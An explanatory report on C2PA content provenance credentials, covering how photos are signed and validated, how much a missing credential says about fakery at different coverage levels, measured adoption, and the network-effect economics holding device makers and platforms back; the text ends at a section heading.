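# Adoption dynamics and network effects of content provenance standards

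## What a content credential is and how it reaches a viewer

A content provenance standard is a shared format for recording where a digital file came from and how people and software have changed it since. The leading standard is C2PA, named after the group of technology and media companies behind it, the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A record in this format, called a content credential, is signed and tamper-evident, and software can check it. It can be stored inside a photo, video, sound recording or document. A camera can attach a credential when it takes a picture, an AI image generator when it produces an image, and a publisher when it posts one.

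Use of the standard is generally voluntary, so a photo without a credential may be a fake or may come from an ordinary camera that does not sign its pictures. The US National Security Agency's *Content Credentials* (2025), issued jointly with the agency's Australian, Canadian and British counterparts, advises that missing provenance should not automatically make a file less trustworthy, since people may leave it out for privacy or because they lack the technology. The IPTC (2026), a standards body for the news industry, hopes that a missing credential will one day be enough to signal that content might not deserve trust. Both positions can be right at different levels of adoption. How much a missing credential tells a viewer depends on the share of genuine files that carry one, and that share depends on several parties, none of which controls the others.

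### Origins of the standard

Adobe founded the Content Authenticity Initiative in 2019 to promote provenance technology. Microsoft and the BBC led a similar effort, Project Origin, and in 2021 the two groups set up C2PA to unify their work. C2PA writes the specification, which reached version 1.0 in December 2021. The Content Authenticity Initiative promotes the standard and publishes free software for developers.

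Version 2.0 of the C2PA specification, released in January 2024, changed who signs a credential. Earlier versions allowed a file's history to identify the people and organisations involved. C2PA removed this from the core format and introduced its own trust list, a register meant to cover certificates for hardware and software. Since then, the main signature has come from a tool, such as a camera or an editing program, and a publisher who wants to be named needs an extra signed statement.

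C2PA built a conformance programme to vet the tools on its trust list. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Raising the bar for trust* compares the programme to the schemes that certify Bluetooth and Wi-Fi devices and dates its soft launch to June 2025, while C2PA (2026) dates the launch to late 2025. On 1 January 2026 C2PA froze the interim trust list that had served until the official one was ready. Version 2.3 of the specification, from December 2025, extended the format to live video and plain text, and by July 2026 the IPTC was directing newsrooms to version 2.4.

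C2PA's membership has grown quickly. The NSA counted over 200 members in January 2025, C2PA (2025) reported over 300 that September, and the IPTC reported more than 400 in July 2026. TikTok joined the steering committee that month, according to C2PA's news list. Membership is a poor measure of use, because a company can join without shipping anything, and the IPTC notes that many organisations working on support have yet to launch it.

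### Signing a photograph

When a press photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports the C2PA standard, the camera's software builds a manifest, the technical name for a content credential. The manifest contains statements about the file, which C2PA calls assertions, along with a claim that ties them together and a signature. In the C2PA specification's example, a camera photo carries details of the camera, its GPS position, a thumbnail of the image, and a hash. Every manifest must include a hash or something equivalent, and an assertion of what the tool did to the file, such as "created" or "edited".

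The hash ties the manifest to this particular photo, a link C2PA calls a hard binding. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short number, 256 bits long in the most common variant. Altering one pixel gives a completely different number, and nobody can feasibly build a second file with the same one. The camera computes the hash over the bytes of the photo but skips the part of the file where the manifest will be stored, since a manifest cannot contain a hash of itself.

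Next the camera lists the assertions in the claim and signs the claim with a private key, a secret number stored in the device. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the signature was made with that private key. The signature covers the claim, the claim covers the assertions, and one of the assertions holds the hash of the pixels. If someone changes part of the image, the hash no longer matches, and if they also replace the hash, the signature fails.

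A public key is useful only if its owner is known, so the manifest includes a certificate in which a certification authority vouches that the key belongs to a particular product. The certificates follow X.509, the format web browsers use to identify websites. C2PA's trust list names the accepted authorities, and C2PA says a product must pass a conformance and security evaluation before one of them will issue it a certificate. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program*, the certificate also records an assurance level, so that software can distinguish a well-protected device from a weaker one.

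The program that checks all this is a validator, and its verdict on a manifest comes in grades. In C2PA's terms a manifest is:

- *well-formed* if its contents follow the rules of the format;
- *valid* if, in addition, nobody has altered it since signing and the certificate was in date and not revoked;
- *trusted* if, on top of that, the certificate traces back to an authority that the validator accepts.

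The last grade is important for detecting forgery because a forger can write a program that issues its own certificate, uses a camera maker's name and produces valid manifests. Only checking the certificate against the trust list exposes them. A validator may also accept authorities beyond C2PA's list, so two validators can reach different verdicts on the same photo.

A photograph needs to remain verifiable after the certificate used to sign it expires. A time-stamp from an independent authority allows this by showing that the signed file existed while the certificate was valid. A camera in a flooded town, for example, may have no connection to request one. The specification allows the photographer's software to add the time-stamp later, but only before the certificate expires. C2PA notes that without a time-stamp, the manifest becomes invalid once the certificate expires, even though the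 picture has not changed.

The photographer then crops and brightens the picture, which changes the bytes and breaks the camera's hash. An editing program that supports the standard writes a second manifest with a new hash and a list of the edits, and keeps the camera's manifest inside it as an "ingredient". A validator can still verify the camera's signature on the old manifest, but it can't check the old hash because the cropped file no longer contains the original pixels. It relies instead on the editing program's record that the original passed its checks when it was opened. Confidence in the finished news photo therefore depends on the last program to sign it as well as on the camera.

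### What a valid signature leaves open

These checks show whether provenance data is well-formed, intact and from a trusted signer. C2PA states that a credential does not judge whether the data is "true". *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, likewise says that how far viewers can believe the content depends on how far they trust whoever signed it.

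A trusted signature on the flood picture is good evidence that a particular kind of device signed these bytes and, with a time-stamp, that it did so by a certain date. The street could still be a film set, or a newspaper could print the picture under the name of the wrong town. An assertion is a claim by the signer, and a signature on a false assertion still verifies. So does a signature made with a leaked key, or one made by a camera that a fault allowed to sign a picture it never took.

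The simplest way to get a misleading credential is to photograph an AI-generated image on a screen with a signing camera. The credential accurately certifies that the camera took a photograph. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution* tries to prevent this by separately checking that the subject was three-dimensional. A staged scene would pass the check, since actors and props have depth. As of December 2026, Sony's service covers only still images.

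### Capture credentials and AI marks

The same format serves two quite different purposes, and a good deal of confusion about provenance comes from running them together. A capture credential is a record that a camera or phone signs when it takes a picture, and it supports the claim that the picture is real. An AI mark is a machine-readable sign that a model made or altered a file. OpenAI, Google, Adobe and Microsoft all embed C2PA manifests in the output of their AI tools, according to the IPTC, and there the manifest is an AI mark. (Apple has taken its own route to signed capture, outside C2PA, with a camera mode on the iPhone 18 Pro that InfoQ's *Apple Reference Image Signs Photos at the Sensor* (2026) describes.)

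Someone who wants to pass off a fake as real has reason to remove its AI mark or to obtain a capture credential for it. Removing the mark is easy when it is attached metadata. The IPTC describes C2PA metadata as removable by design, because many ordinary tools drop metadata for legitimate reasons. Obtaining a capture credential for a fake takes a stolen key, a compromised device or a photograph of a screen. An AI mark is therefore most informative when it is present, and it mainly catches people who made no effort to hide their use of AI. Young and colleagues warn of "reversal" attacks, in which someone adds an AI mark to a genuine picture so that it looks synthetic.

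One file can have both kinds of history. Samsung's Galaxy S25 adds C2PA metadata to images that its owner edits with AI, and a photo from a signing camera can pass through an AI editing tool before publication. Young and colleagues expect most media to become partly synthetic, in which case the useful information will be which part of the picture changed and how.

Watermarks and fingerprints do not depend on metadata staying attached to the file. A watermark is a signal hidden in the content through slight changes to the pixels or sound, which a decoder can find later. A fingerprint is calculated from the content, without adding anything to the file, and compared with a database to find a match or near match. C2PA uses both to recover missing manifests. If a website strips the manifest from the flood photo, a watermark can still hold an identifier that leads to a stored copy. If there is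 no watermark, software can use a fingerprint to search for the copy.

Watermarks and fingerprints are less certain than a signature because both rely on statistical matching, which sometimes misses a match or returns a wrong one. C2PA recommends that a person review the results of a fingerprint search. Young and colleagues conclude that fingerprinting cannot give high-confidence results, though it is still useful to investigators, and that it is better to combine a securely signed manifest with a watermark that can be used to recover it.

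### From the newsroom to the screen

When the photographer files the flood picture to a newspaper, the newspaper may well remove the camera's signature deliberately. A manifest can contain the place and exact time of capture, which may endanger a photographer or a source. The specification allows redaction of such details, but few tools implement it properly. Until they do, the IPTC recommends "clean slate stamping", in which the publisher deletes every existing manifest and signs a new one containing only information it is willing to vouch for. The newspaper adds its name in a separate statement, signed with a second certificate, which validators can check against the IPTC's list of verified news publishers. This is a sensible way to protect people in danger, but it means that readers must rely on the newspaper's word, because even a genuine photo from a signing camera can reach them without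 a capture credential.

The newspaper's website makes copies of the picture in several sizes for phones and laptops. Each copy has different bytes, so it needs its own signature. The delivery network that sends out the copies may strip their metadata unless an engineer has configured it not to. When a reader reposts the picture on a social network, the site usually makes another version.

Even if a credential survives, viewers may not see it. According to the IPTC in July 2026, viewers see nothing unless they have installed a browser extension or use a site that displays credentials. LinkedIn, for example, overlays a small "cr" pin on the image, and clicking it shows the tool used and the certificate's owner. However, the copy that LinkedIn serves has lost its manifest, so users cannot check it with an independent validator and have to accept LinkedIn's reading.

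A credential helps a viewer only if someone signs the file, the file keeps the record, an app shows it, and the viewer notices it. If any of these steps fails, the viewer sees a picture that seems to have no credential and usually can't tell which step failed.

Losses at the four steps multiply. If half of the pictures reaching each step got through it, one in sixteen would get through all four. If every camera began to sign while the other steps stayed at one half, the share would rise only to one in eight. Even at 90 per cent for each step, about a third of pictures would drop out. Coverage, the share of genuine files that reach a viewer with a valid capture credential still attached, depends on signing and on keeping the record. Display and attention determine whether anyone can use the credential.

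## When a missing credential counts as evidence

Suppose a picture editor has 1,000 photos, 900 genuine and 100 fake, and none of the fakes carries a valid capture credential. If half of the genuine photos have a credential, 450 genuine photos and all 100 fakes lack one. A missing credential then raises the chance that a photo is fake from 10 per cent to 18.2 per cent (100 in 550), so the photo is still probably genuine. If 90 per cent of the genuine photos had a credential, only 90 genuine photos would lack one, and the chance of a fake would be 52.6 per cent (100 in 190).

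The same reasoning works for any numbers. Let r stand for coverage and f for the share of fakes that carry a valid capture credential. A fake lacks a credential with probability 1 − f, and a genuine file lacks one with probability 1 − r. Dividing the first by the second gives the likelihood ratio of absence, which is how much more probable a missing credential is if a file is fake than if it is genuine:

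(1 − f) / (1 − r)

By Bayes' rule, the standard method for revising a probability in the light of evidence, the odds that the file is fake after a check finds no credential are the odds before the check times this ratio. A 10 per cent chance is odds of 1 to 9. With r at 90 per cent and f at zero, the ratio is 10, so the odds become 10 to 9, a probability of 52.6 per cent again. The table below keeps f at zero and the starting probability at 10 per cent.

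| Coverage (r) | Genuine photos without a credential, out of 900 | Likelihood ratio of absence | Chance that a photo without a credential is fake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22% | 898 | 1.002 | 10.0% |
| 20% | 720 | 1.25 | 12.2% |
| 50% | 450 | 2 | 18.2% |
| 90% | 90 | 10 | 52.6% |
| 99% | 9 | 100 | 91.7% |

Most of the increase comes at the bottom of the table, where coverage is highest. Going from no coverage to half adds about 8 percentage points to the probability that an unsigned photo is not genuine, while going from 90 to 99 per cent adds 39. The likelihood ratio grows tenfold only when the share of genuine files without a credential shrinks tenfold. Raising coverage from nothing to 40 per cent would be a great success for the companies involved, but it would increase the probability only from 10 to 15.6 per cent.

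The chance that a photo without a credential is fake also depends on the starting probability. If 1 photo in 100 is fake, a missing credential at 90 per cent coverage raises the chance of a fake to only 9.2 per cent. With f at zero and a starting probability of p, a missing credential makes a fake more likely than not once coverage exceeds 1 − p/(1 − p). That threshold is 88.9 per cent when 1 photo in 10 is fake and 99.0 per cent when 1 in 100 is. Much lower coverage is enough for a viewer who has independent grounds for doubt. If the viewer already thinks a photo is as likely to be fake as real, a missing credential at 50 per cent coverage raises the chance of a fake to 66.7 per cent.

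Setting f to zero is optimistic, since a forger can photograph a screen or steal a key. But forged credentials barely weaken the inference from a missing credential. If 5 per cent of fakes had one, the ratio at 90 per cent coverage would fall from 10 to 9.5. They weaken the inference from a valid credential much more, because it depends on r divided by f. At the same coverage, a valid credential would go from proving that a photo is genuine to being only 18 times as common among genuine photos as among fakes.

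A credential's presence therefore becomes useful much earlier in adoption than its absence. If 1 genuine photo in 100 and 1 fake in 10,000 carried a capture credential, finding one would be strong evidence that a photo is genuine. A missing credential would be equally strong evidence of a fake only if 99 per cent of genuine photos carried one. A photographer can benefit from a signing camera while hardly anyone else owns one, but a missing credential counts against a forger only when nearly everyone else is signing.

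### Coverage is a product

Coverage is the share of genuine files that get signed multiplied by the share of signed files that keep their credential. If cameras sign 40 per cent of genuine pictures and half of those keep the credential through upload, coverage is 20 per cent, and a missing credential raises the editor's estimate that a picture is fake from 10 to 12.2 per cent. If the two shares were equal, each would have to be about 94 per cent to reach the 88.9 per cent threshold. If half of all credentials are lost before the files reach the editor, even universal signing leaves coverage at 50 per cent and the likelihood ratio at 2.

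The IPTC's Metawatch, a monthly crawl that reads the metadata embedded in photos on news sites, gives some idea of how much survives publication. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), 89.3 per cent of the images in the September 2026 run had no embedded metadata. The crawler cannot tell whether a publisher stripped the data or never had it, but cameras write at least some metadata into almost every photo, so stripping is probably the main cause. If credentials fared no better than other metadata, at most 10.7 per cent would survive. In that case, even if every camera signed every picture, a missing credential on a news site would raise the chance that a photo is fake only from 10 to 11.1 per cent.

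Credentials may survive even less often than ordinary metadata. A website that makes a smaller copy of a photo can copy the credit line across, but the smaller copy needs a new signature. However, a publisher can sign each copy at the very end of production, when few remaining steps could strip the credential, though readers then get the publisher's credential instead of the camera's.

Metadata survival doesn't seem to be improving on its own. A similar study by the company IMATAG in 2018 found no embedded metadata on 80 per cent of editorial images. Metawatch's newer figure is nine points higher, even though its sample should have made it lower. IMATAG took every image wider than 400 pixels, while Metawatch takes only the lead photo of each article, which is the one most likely to come from an agency with its credit intact.

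Individual publishers can fix the problem, though. IMATAG found credit information on none of USA Today's images in 2019, and Metawatch found it on 95 per cent of the paper's lead photos in 2026. The Washington Post's share fell from 31 per cent to zero. Across four of the 2026 runs, nine publishers went from no metadata to some, and eighteen went from some to none.

### Measured coverage

Metawatch also looks for C2PA manifests. Its run of 1 July 2026 found them on 15 of 6,845 images, or 0.22 per cent (first row of the table above). The breakdown in IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) shows that even this overstates coverage. OpenAI had signed six of the fifteen, so those were AI marks. Four were the IPTC's own, on its own website, and the rest came from Adobe (three) and Canva (two). No camera maker signed any. An editing program can enclose a camera's manifest inside its own, so the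 Adobe and Canva files might have begun with a capture credential, but they account for at most five images, or 0.07 per cent. Thirteen manifests passed validation. One failed because the image had changed after signing, and the other because the certificate had expired.

IPTC's *Metawatch* (2026) found that by 1 November the share had risen to 0.54 per cent of 7,350 images from 477 sites in 122 countries, which is about 40 images. The share had more than doubled in four months, although some of that growth may reflect a longer list of publishers. Even if all 40 images had valid capture credentials, the likelihood ratio for a missing credential would be 1.005.

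Metawatch's sample shows trends at news publishers well but is of little use for much else. It takes one lead image from each of up to 20 recent articles per site, so a small site counts as much as a huge one. It leaves out social networks, where many people see most of their pictures. Some publishers send crawlers a different version of a page than they send readers. The preference for lead photos probably raises the figure, since publishers are more likely to keep metadata on large images than on thumbnails.

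A count from Japan is much higher. Uravation, a Tokyo company that provides training in generative AI, offers a free online tool for checking whether a picture is AI-made. Media Innovation's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割 Uravation調査* (21 November 2026) reported on the 31,734 checks the tool ran between 16 September and 1 November. The tool found C2PA data in 5.8 per cent of them and no record of AI generation, capture or editing in 87.3 per cent.

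People take a picture to such a tool because they already doubt it, so AI images are surely over-represented, and many of the C2PA records must be AI marks. The split by file type supports that reading. GameBusiness.jp's *来歴情報「C2PA」付き画像は5.8%、生成AI記録ありでも「可能性高い」判定は約4割* (2026) reports C2PA data in 14.6 per cent of PNG files, a format that image generators often use, 1.9 per cent of JPEG files, the usual format for photos, and 0.3 per cent of WebP files, which websites use for compressed copies. The figures also count checks, so a picture that many people uploaded counts many times. Nearly a third of the checks came in the week beginning 26 October.

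The 5.8 per cent is therefore too high as an estimate of r, perhaps by a wide margin. This hardly matters for the inference from absence, because even if r were 5.8 per cent, a missing credential would raise a 10 per cent suspicion only to 10.6 per cent. At this level of coverage, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) is right to call a manifest "silent when absent", and *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) is right that missing credentials leave the origin of a file unresolved. Both claims hold for the web in 2026, but neither would hold at 95 per cent coverage.

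### Choosing the reference class

All of these figures are averages, and an average over the whole web is often the wrong one to use. Coverage depends on the group of files being considered, which statisticians call the reference class, and some groups have far more of it than others. Ukraine's public broadcaster signs its journalism, and a Japanese broadcaster disclosed in October 2026 that it had been using C2PA in production for a year, according to the IPTC. If such a broadcaster signs every bulletin, a file that supposedly came straight from it and is presented as a bulletin should have a signature. A missing signature is then a good reason to question the file, whatever the average for the whole web.

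A news agency could build a class like this. In May, Canon (2026) began to roll out a system for news organisations that issues certificates, applies time-stamps and checks the history of images from two of its professional cameras. An agency that gave these cameras to all its photographers and received the files directly would control both whether files were signed and whether their credentials survived. If its records showed that 99 per cent of genuine files arrived with a valid credential, a missing one would give a likelihood ratio of 100 against the file being genuine, and a photo editor should probably ring the photographer before publishing it.

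The reference class changes once the agency's picture leaves its system. A reader who finds a screenshot of it on a social network is looking at one of many reposted agency pictures, and hardly any of those have a credential, whether or not they are genuine. The ratio for the reader is therefore close to 1. The reference class has to include how a file arrived as well as its supposed source, so a missing credential that would alarm the editor can be almost no evidence for the reader.

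Publishers also differ in how often their sites preserve photo credit data. Most lead photos on USA Today's site keep it, while Metawatch found none on the Guardian's site that did. If agencies signed all their pictures and credentials survived publication as often as credit data does, a missing credential would be suspicious on USA Today's site and uninformative on the Guardian's.

A class can fail the test even when most of its items carry a manifest. Metawatch's November run sampled five images from the IPTC's own website, and four had manifests, according to the crawler's page for the site in IPTC (2026), so signing seems normal there. But all four failed validation, under a catch-all category for errors other than tampering, expiry or an unknown signer, so valid coverage in this tiny sample was zero. The cause may be only a mismatch between the software that signed the images and the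 software that checked them. A reader who assumed that the IPTC signs everything, and distrusted whatever did not verify, would have distrusted all five.

The most serious mistakes come from applying one class's high signing rate to another. *Synthetic Doubt and the Integrity of Digital Proof* (2026), which concerns evidence before the International Criminal Court, argues that a missing credential cannot be fatal to material that witnesses, victims or journalists collected in a conflict zone on ordinary devices. It treats absence there as ordinarily neutral. The formula gives the same answer. If almost none of the phones in a besieged town sign their videos, r is near zero and the ratio is about 1, so a judge who began with a 10 per cent doubt should still have a 10 per cent doubt. A judge who used a newsroom's 90 per cent signing rate instead would arrive at a 52.6 per cent doubt, with no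 evidence to support the increase.

For some classes of files, a missing credential is reassuring. PetaPixel's *Thanks to a Disjointed Rollout, C2PA Content Credentials Look Stuck* (2025) criticized Samsung's Galaxy S25 phones for adding C2PA data to a picture only if its owner had edited it with AI. If a file comes directly from such a phone, a missing credential is therefore evidence that the photo was not edited with AI.

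Forgers can also choose which class of source to imitate. If nearly all agency photos were signed, a sensible forger would stop imitating agencies and pass off the fake as a bystander's phone video. Agency photos would become safer to trust, but a larger share of bystander videos would be fake, and a missing credential wouldn't help anyone tell which ones.

### When the missing record is an AI mark

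A missing AI mark can also be evidence that a picture is real. If AI companies marked everything their models made and the marks always survived, any picture without one would have to be real. Suppose all 100 fakes among the 1,000 photos are AI-made and half reach the editor with a readable AI mark. That leaves 50 fakes among 950 unmarked pictures, so the chance that an unmarked picture is fake drops from 10 to 5.3 per cent. If 90 per cent of the fakes kept a mark, it would drop to 1.1 per cent. The share of fakes that reach the editor marked is the share that generators mark multiplied by the share of marks that survive. If generators marked 80 per cent of the fakes and half of the marks survived, 40 per cent would arrive marked, and the chance that an unmarked picture is fake would be about 6 per cent.

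A viewer also has to know which marks to look for. For an experiment on social media labels, *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) recorded what each test file carried before upload. An image from Meta's generator had a label in its metadata but no C2PA manifest, visible mark or SynthID, Google's watermark. An image from the video editor CapCut had a C2PA manifest and a visible mark but no SynthID. Someone who checked only for SynthID would have found nothing on either image.

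Checking tools have the same gap. OpenAI's public page for checking images and sound files finds marks only from OpenAI's own products, so a picture from any other company's model could return "no signal". Tools that cover several companies reduce the problem. 林 (2026), in *Google、AI生成物の判定ツールを一般公開 OpenAIやNVIDIA製サービスも対象に*, reported that Google opened its SynthID Detector to the public on 7 October 2026 and that it also covers services from OpenAI and Nvidia.

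The harder problem is that someone making an image to deceive would use a model that doesn't mark its output, or strip the mark. *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (Susser, Thickstun and Vidan, 2026) lists the objection that some people run models on their own computers and some providers won't take part in any marking scheme. Even if 80 per cent of all AI images had a mark, the share among images made to deceive could be very low. That second share belongs in the calculation, but it is hard to measure. A missing AI mark is therefore better evidence that a picture isn't carelessly posted AI output than that it is real.

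Software that judges a picture by its appearance is a weak substitute for a credential. Uravation's checker reads each image's metadata and also scores its appearance. In the 2,139 checks where the metadata recorded that AI had made the image, the visual score reached the tool's threshold for "probably AI" only 39.9 per cent of the time, according to GameBusiness.jp. It was below 40 out of 100 in 45.7 per cent of them. Without the metadata, the tool would have missed most of these images.

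Many files have neither an AI mark nor a capture credential. The missing mark makes a file more likely to be genuine, while the missing credential makes it more likely to be fake. Suppose 30 per cent of fakes carry an AI mark and 0.22 per cent of genuine photos carry a capture credential. Of the 1,000 photos, 70 fakes and 898 genuine ones have no record, so the chance that a photo with no record is fake is 7.2 per cent, down from 10 per cent at the start. A file with no record is therefore slightly more likely to be genuine than the average file, the opposite of what some advocates of provenance hope for. This will change only when capture credentials become more common among genuine photos than AI marks are among fakes.

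### The case for treating absence as suspect

Removing an AI mark from a fake's metadata makes the file look like most others, so a deceiver loses nothing by doing it unless people distrust files without metadata. Susser and colleagues argue that, to deter removal, whoever authenticates content would have to treat missing metadata as a reason for suspicion, which is reasonable only if genuine content carries provenance data too. A scheme that began as a way to label AI output would then have to cover ordinary photos as well.

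*仏AFPとDalet、ニュース動画の来歴証明で提携 C2PA標準を配信ワークフローに統合へ* (久遠, 2026) reports that an executive at the news agency Agence France-Presse has called for watermarks on all content, whether or not AI made it, which goes further than the European Union's AI Act requires. Watermarks can outlast metadata, but a missing watermark would still mean little unless nearly all genuine files had one.

Susser and colleagues doubt that the conditions can be met on the open web. They say the argument assumes a fairly stable and centralised environment, participants who aren't trying to defeat the system, and many different sites that all preserve and read the metadata. They would use watermarks to estimate how much synthetic content is circulating on a platform, much as epidemiologists test wastewater to track a disease. Partial marking is less of a problem for this purpose. If 12 per cent of a music service's uploads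 were watermarked, and the service knew that 60 per cent of AI tracks kept their watermarks, it could estimate the AI share at about 20 per cent without judging any single track. It would still need a sound estimate of the 60 per cent figure, and people who strip watermarks on purpose would make that hard to get.

The deterrence argument is sound within a class where coverage is already high. An agency that rejects unsigned files from its own staff makes removing credentials pointless and does little harm to honest photographers. On a general platform, the harm depends on r. A platform that flagged every file without a capture credential would flag all 100 fakes among the 1,000 photos. It would also flag 9 of the 900 genuine photos at 99 per cent coverage, 450 at 50 per cent, and 898 at the level Metawatch measured in July.

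Suspicion of unsigned content might raise coverage by itself, if honest people began signing to avoid it. This process, in which silence comes to be read as bad news, is called unravelling. A platform that tried to start it early by warning users about unsigned content would raise false alarms for years, and by the time its warnings became accurate, users would have good reason to ignore them.

The false alarms would also fall more heavily on some people than on others. In *Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a review for the World Privacy Forum, Kate Kaye and Pam Dixon (2025) warn that systems that use the standard to judge trust can already count missing C2PA metadata against a file. If 90 per cent of genuine files had credentials, many of the rest would come from old or cheap phones, from apps that strip metadata, and from people who had turned signing off because being identified could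 get them arrested.

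## Why adopters wait for one another

Coverage depends on decisions by two groups of companies, and each has a reason to let the other go first. A phone maker gains little from signing pictures if the platforms where people view them don't show credentials, and a platform gains little from showing credentials when hardly any uploads have them. Economists have studied this kind of problem since the 1970s, when telephone companies wanted to know how to launch a service that would be useful only once other people had it.

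### Critical mass

A product has a network effect when it becomes more valuable to each user as more people use it. *Network Externalities, Competition, and Compatibility* (Katz and Shapiro, 1985) describes several sources of this effect. On a telephone network the effect is direct, because every new subscriber is one more person to call. With computers it is indirect, because other people's purchases help a buyer by encouraging companies to write more software. The effect is mostly indirect for credentials too. One photographer's signed pictures do little for another photographer until there are enough signed pictures that platforms decide to display credentials.

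Jeffrey Rohlfs, an economist at Bell Laboratories, worked out in 1974 why such products are hard to launch. Schmalensee (2011), in *Jeffrey Rohlfs' 1974 Model of Facebook*, explains the simplest version. Each person has a full value for the service, which is what it would be worth to them if everyone else had it too. Its current worth to them is that full value multiplied by the share of people who have joined. Suppose full values range evenly from 0 to 100 across the population and the price is 16. If 20 per cent of people have joined, the service is worth a fifth of its full value, so only people with a full value of at least 80 will pay, and they are 20 per cent of the population. The market can stay at that level, but the balance is unstable. If membership slips to 15 per cent, the service is no longer worth 16 to anyone and everybody leaves. If it rises to 30 per cent, 47 per cent of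 people want to join, and growth continues until 80 per cent have.

The critical mass in this example is 20 per cent. Lowering the price to 9 reduces it to 10 per cent. The service cannot survive at any price above 25, although three quarters of people would value it at more than 25 if everybody joined.

Rohlfs separated the question of whether a service could sustain itself from the question of how to start it. To start one, he suggested giving it free to a chosen group for a limited time, or charging a low price that rises with membership. A giveaway that stopped short of critical mass would fail completely, and he called half measures "worse than useless". Starting is easier if people belong to groups that mostly talk among themselves, since each group can reach its own critical mass. Schmalensee notes that Facebook's university-by-university launch could have come from Rohlfs's paper.

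Rohlfs assumed that people could join and leave easily and reacted only to current membership. In Katz and Shapiro's model, buyers have to commit before they know how large the network will be, so they act on a forecast, and a firm can dominate simply because buyers expect it to. Rohlfs's model fits platforms, which can switch labels on or off in a software update. Katz and Shapiro's fits camera makers, which have to decide while designing a product that people will use for years, and so care about how many views will show credentials over that whole period. If makers were confident that platforms would soon display credentials, they might start signing now and thereby lead platforms to display them.

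Existing practice also has an advantage. Farrell and Saloner (1986), in *Installed Base and Compatibility*, showed that when a market moves gradually to a new standard, the first to switch bear a disproportionate share of the burden of incompatibility. This can produce "excess inertia", in which a market stays with an old standard even though most of its members would be better off with the new one.

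### Why authentication is harder to start

The first few telephone subscribers could at least call each other, but Ozment and Schechter (2006), in *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols*, argue that authentication has an extra difficulty. They use email as an example. Bob receives an unsigned message that appears to come from Alice. If Alice signs all her mail, the message is a forgery. If she doesn't, it may well be real. Unless Bob knows whether Alice signs all her mail, he has to either accept all unsigned mail and lose most of the protection that signatures offer, or reject it all and lose mail from everyone who hasn't adopted signing.

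As more people sign their mail, rejecting unsigned mail means losing fewer legitimate messages. Ozment and Schechter place the tipping point where the benefit of authentication exceeds that loss. So few photos are signed in 2026 that a photo editor who rejected unsigned ones would lose far more than they gained.

Their remedy is to let adopters make an unforgeable announcement that they always sign, using DNSSEC, a system of signatures for the directory that turns website names into internet addresses. Bob could then reject unsigned mail in Alice's name and still accept unsigned mail from people who have made no such promise. A news agency could likewise declare that it signs every picture it releases, which would give it some protection from impostors immediately, whatever anyone else did. The remedy is weaker for photos because, unlike an email, a picture on a social network need not name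 its source. If it names no photographer, camera or agency, there is no promise to check it against.

### A model of device makers and platforms

A small model with invented numbers shows how the two sides hold each other back. A device maker signs pictures if

b + v·p > c

where b is what signing is worth to the maker even if no platform shows credentials, v is the extra benefit if every platform did, p is the share of views in which credentials are shown, and c is the cost. A platform shows credentials if

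w·s > k

where s is the share of uploads that are signed, w is the benefit to the platform if all of them were, and k is the cost of showing them. Let b be 1, v be 10 and c be 3. Signing then pays once p is above 0.2, because 1 + 10 × 0.2 = 3. With w at 20 and k at 5, showing credentials pays once s is above 0.25.

If no maker signs and no platform shows credentials, a maker that starts signing gets 1 at a cost of 3, and a platform that starts showing credentials gets nothing at a cost of 5. If all of them do, each maker gets 11 at a cost of 3 and each platform gets 20 at a cost of 5. Both situations are stable because no company gains by changing course alone. The second is better for everyone, with a net gain of 8 for each maker and 15 for each platform, but a maker whose devices produce a tenth of all uploads can raise s, the share of uploads that are signed, only to 0.1 by itself.

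Between the two extremes, the outcome depends on the starting point. If p and s both start at 0.1, makers and platforms give up, but if both start at 0.3, they carry on until adoption is complete. If p starts at 0.3 and s at 0.1, makers want to start signing while platforms want to stop showing credentials, and the outcome depends on who moves faster. Schmalensee similarly reports, from his work with the economist David Evans on businesses that serve two groups of customers, that critical mass depends on how each side adjusts.

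Adoption can fall faster than it can grow, because a platform can drop a label overnight while phones take years to replace. If every new phone signed its pictures, owners replaced a quarter of all phones each year, and all uploads came from phones, the signed share of uploads, s, would reach 0.25 only after a year. Platforms would have to show credentials at a loss until then.

Makers also have to guess what platforms want, and that uncertainty can delay adoption. Ozment and Schechter describe a model that Farrell and Saloner published in 1985, in which identical firms that know one another's preferences always adopt a better standard, and inertia comes from incomplete information. Suppose a maker thinks w is either 4 or 20. If w is 4, platforms would never show credentials, because even universal signing would not cover their cost of 5. If w is 20, the maker expects all platforms to follow.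 Given these beliefs, it should sign only if it puts the chance of 20 above one in five.

### Why a successful niche may not spread

For some makers, b is high. A newspaper that buys professional cameras can check its own photographers' files without any help from platforms. If that makes signing worth 6 to the maker of a press camera, the maker will sign at once, even if p is zero. But suppose press cameras produce 1 per cent of the pictures that people upload. Even if all of them signed, s would be 0.01, and a platform would gain 0.2 from showing credentials, at a cost of 5. Platforms would still have no reason to show them.

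Counting uploads may understate the importance of press photos, because many people look at each one. If press photos accounted for 10 per cent of views and the platform valued credentials by views, it would gain 2, ten times as much as when counting uploads but still not enough to make displaying credentials profitable. A site that mostly shows agency pictures could have a signed share well above 0.25 and profit from doing so. But if such sites accounted for 1 per cent of all views, they would raise a phone maker's benefit from signing by only 0.1. Ozment and Schechter found a comparable pattern in IPsec, an internet security standard. Companies use it for private networks, but that use did little to spread it elsewhere.

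The straight-line benefit, w·s, may also overstate the benefit when adoption is low. Katz and Shapiro assume that each new user adds less value than the one before, and Ozment and Schechter draw most of their curves the same way, so most of the benefit comes early. That assumption is reasonable if a platform wants credentials so that it can put a reassuring label on signed photos. It is wrong if the platform wants to treat missing credentials as a warning sign, since a missing credential is weak evidence until coverage is high.

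Suppose 10 per cent of pictures are fake and no fake has a credential. Universal signing would raise the chance that an unsigned picture is fake from 10 to 100 per cent. The platform needs a quarter of that increase to cover its cost, so the chance must reach 32.5 per cent, which requires 77 per cent coverage. This threshold is about three times as high as in the straight-line version, even though the platform's costs and final benefit are the same. A standard is much more likely to get started if platforms adopt it to mark genuine photos than if they adopt it to detect fakes.

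### Ways past the start

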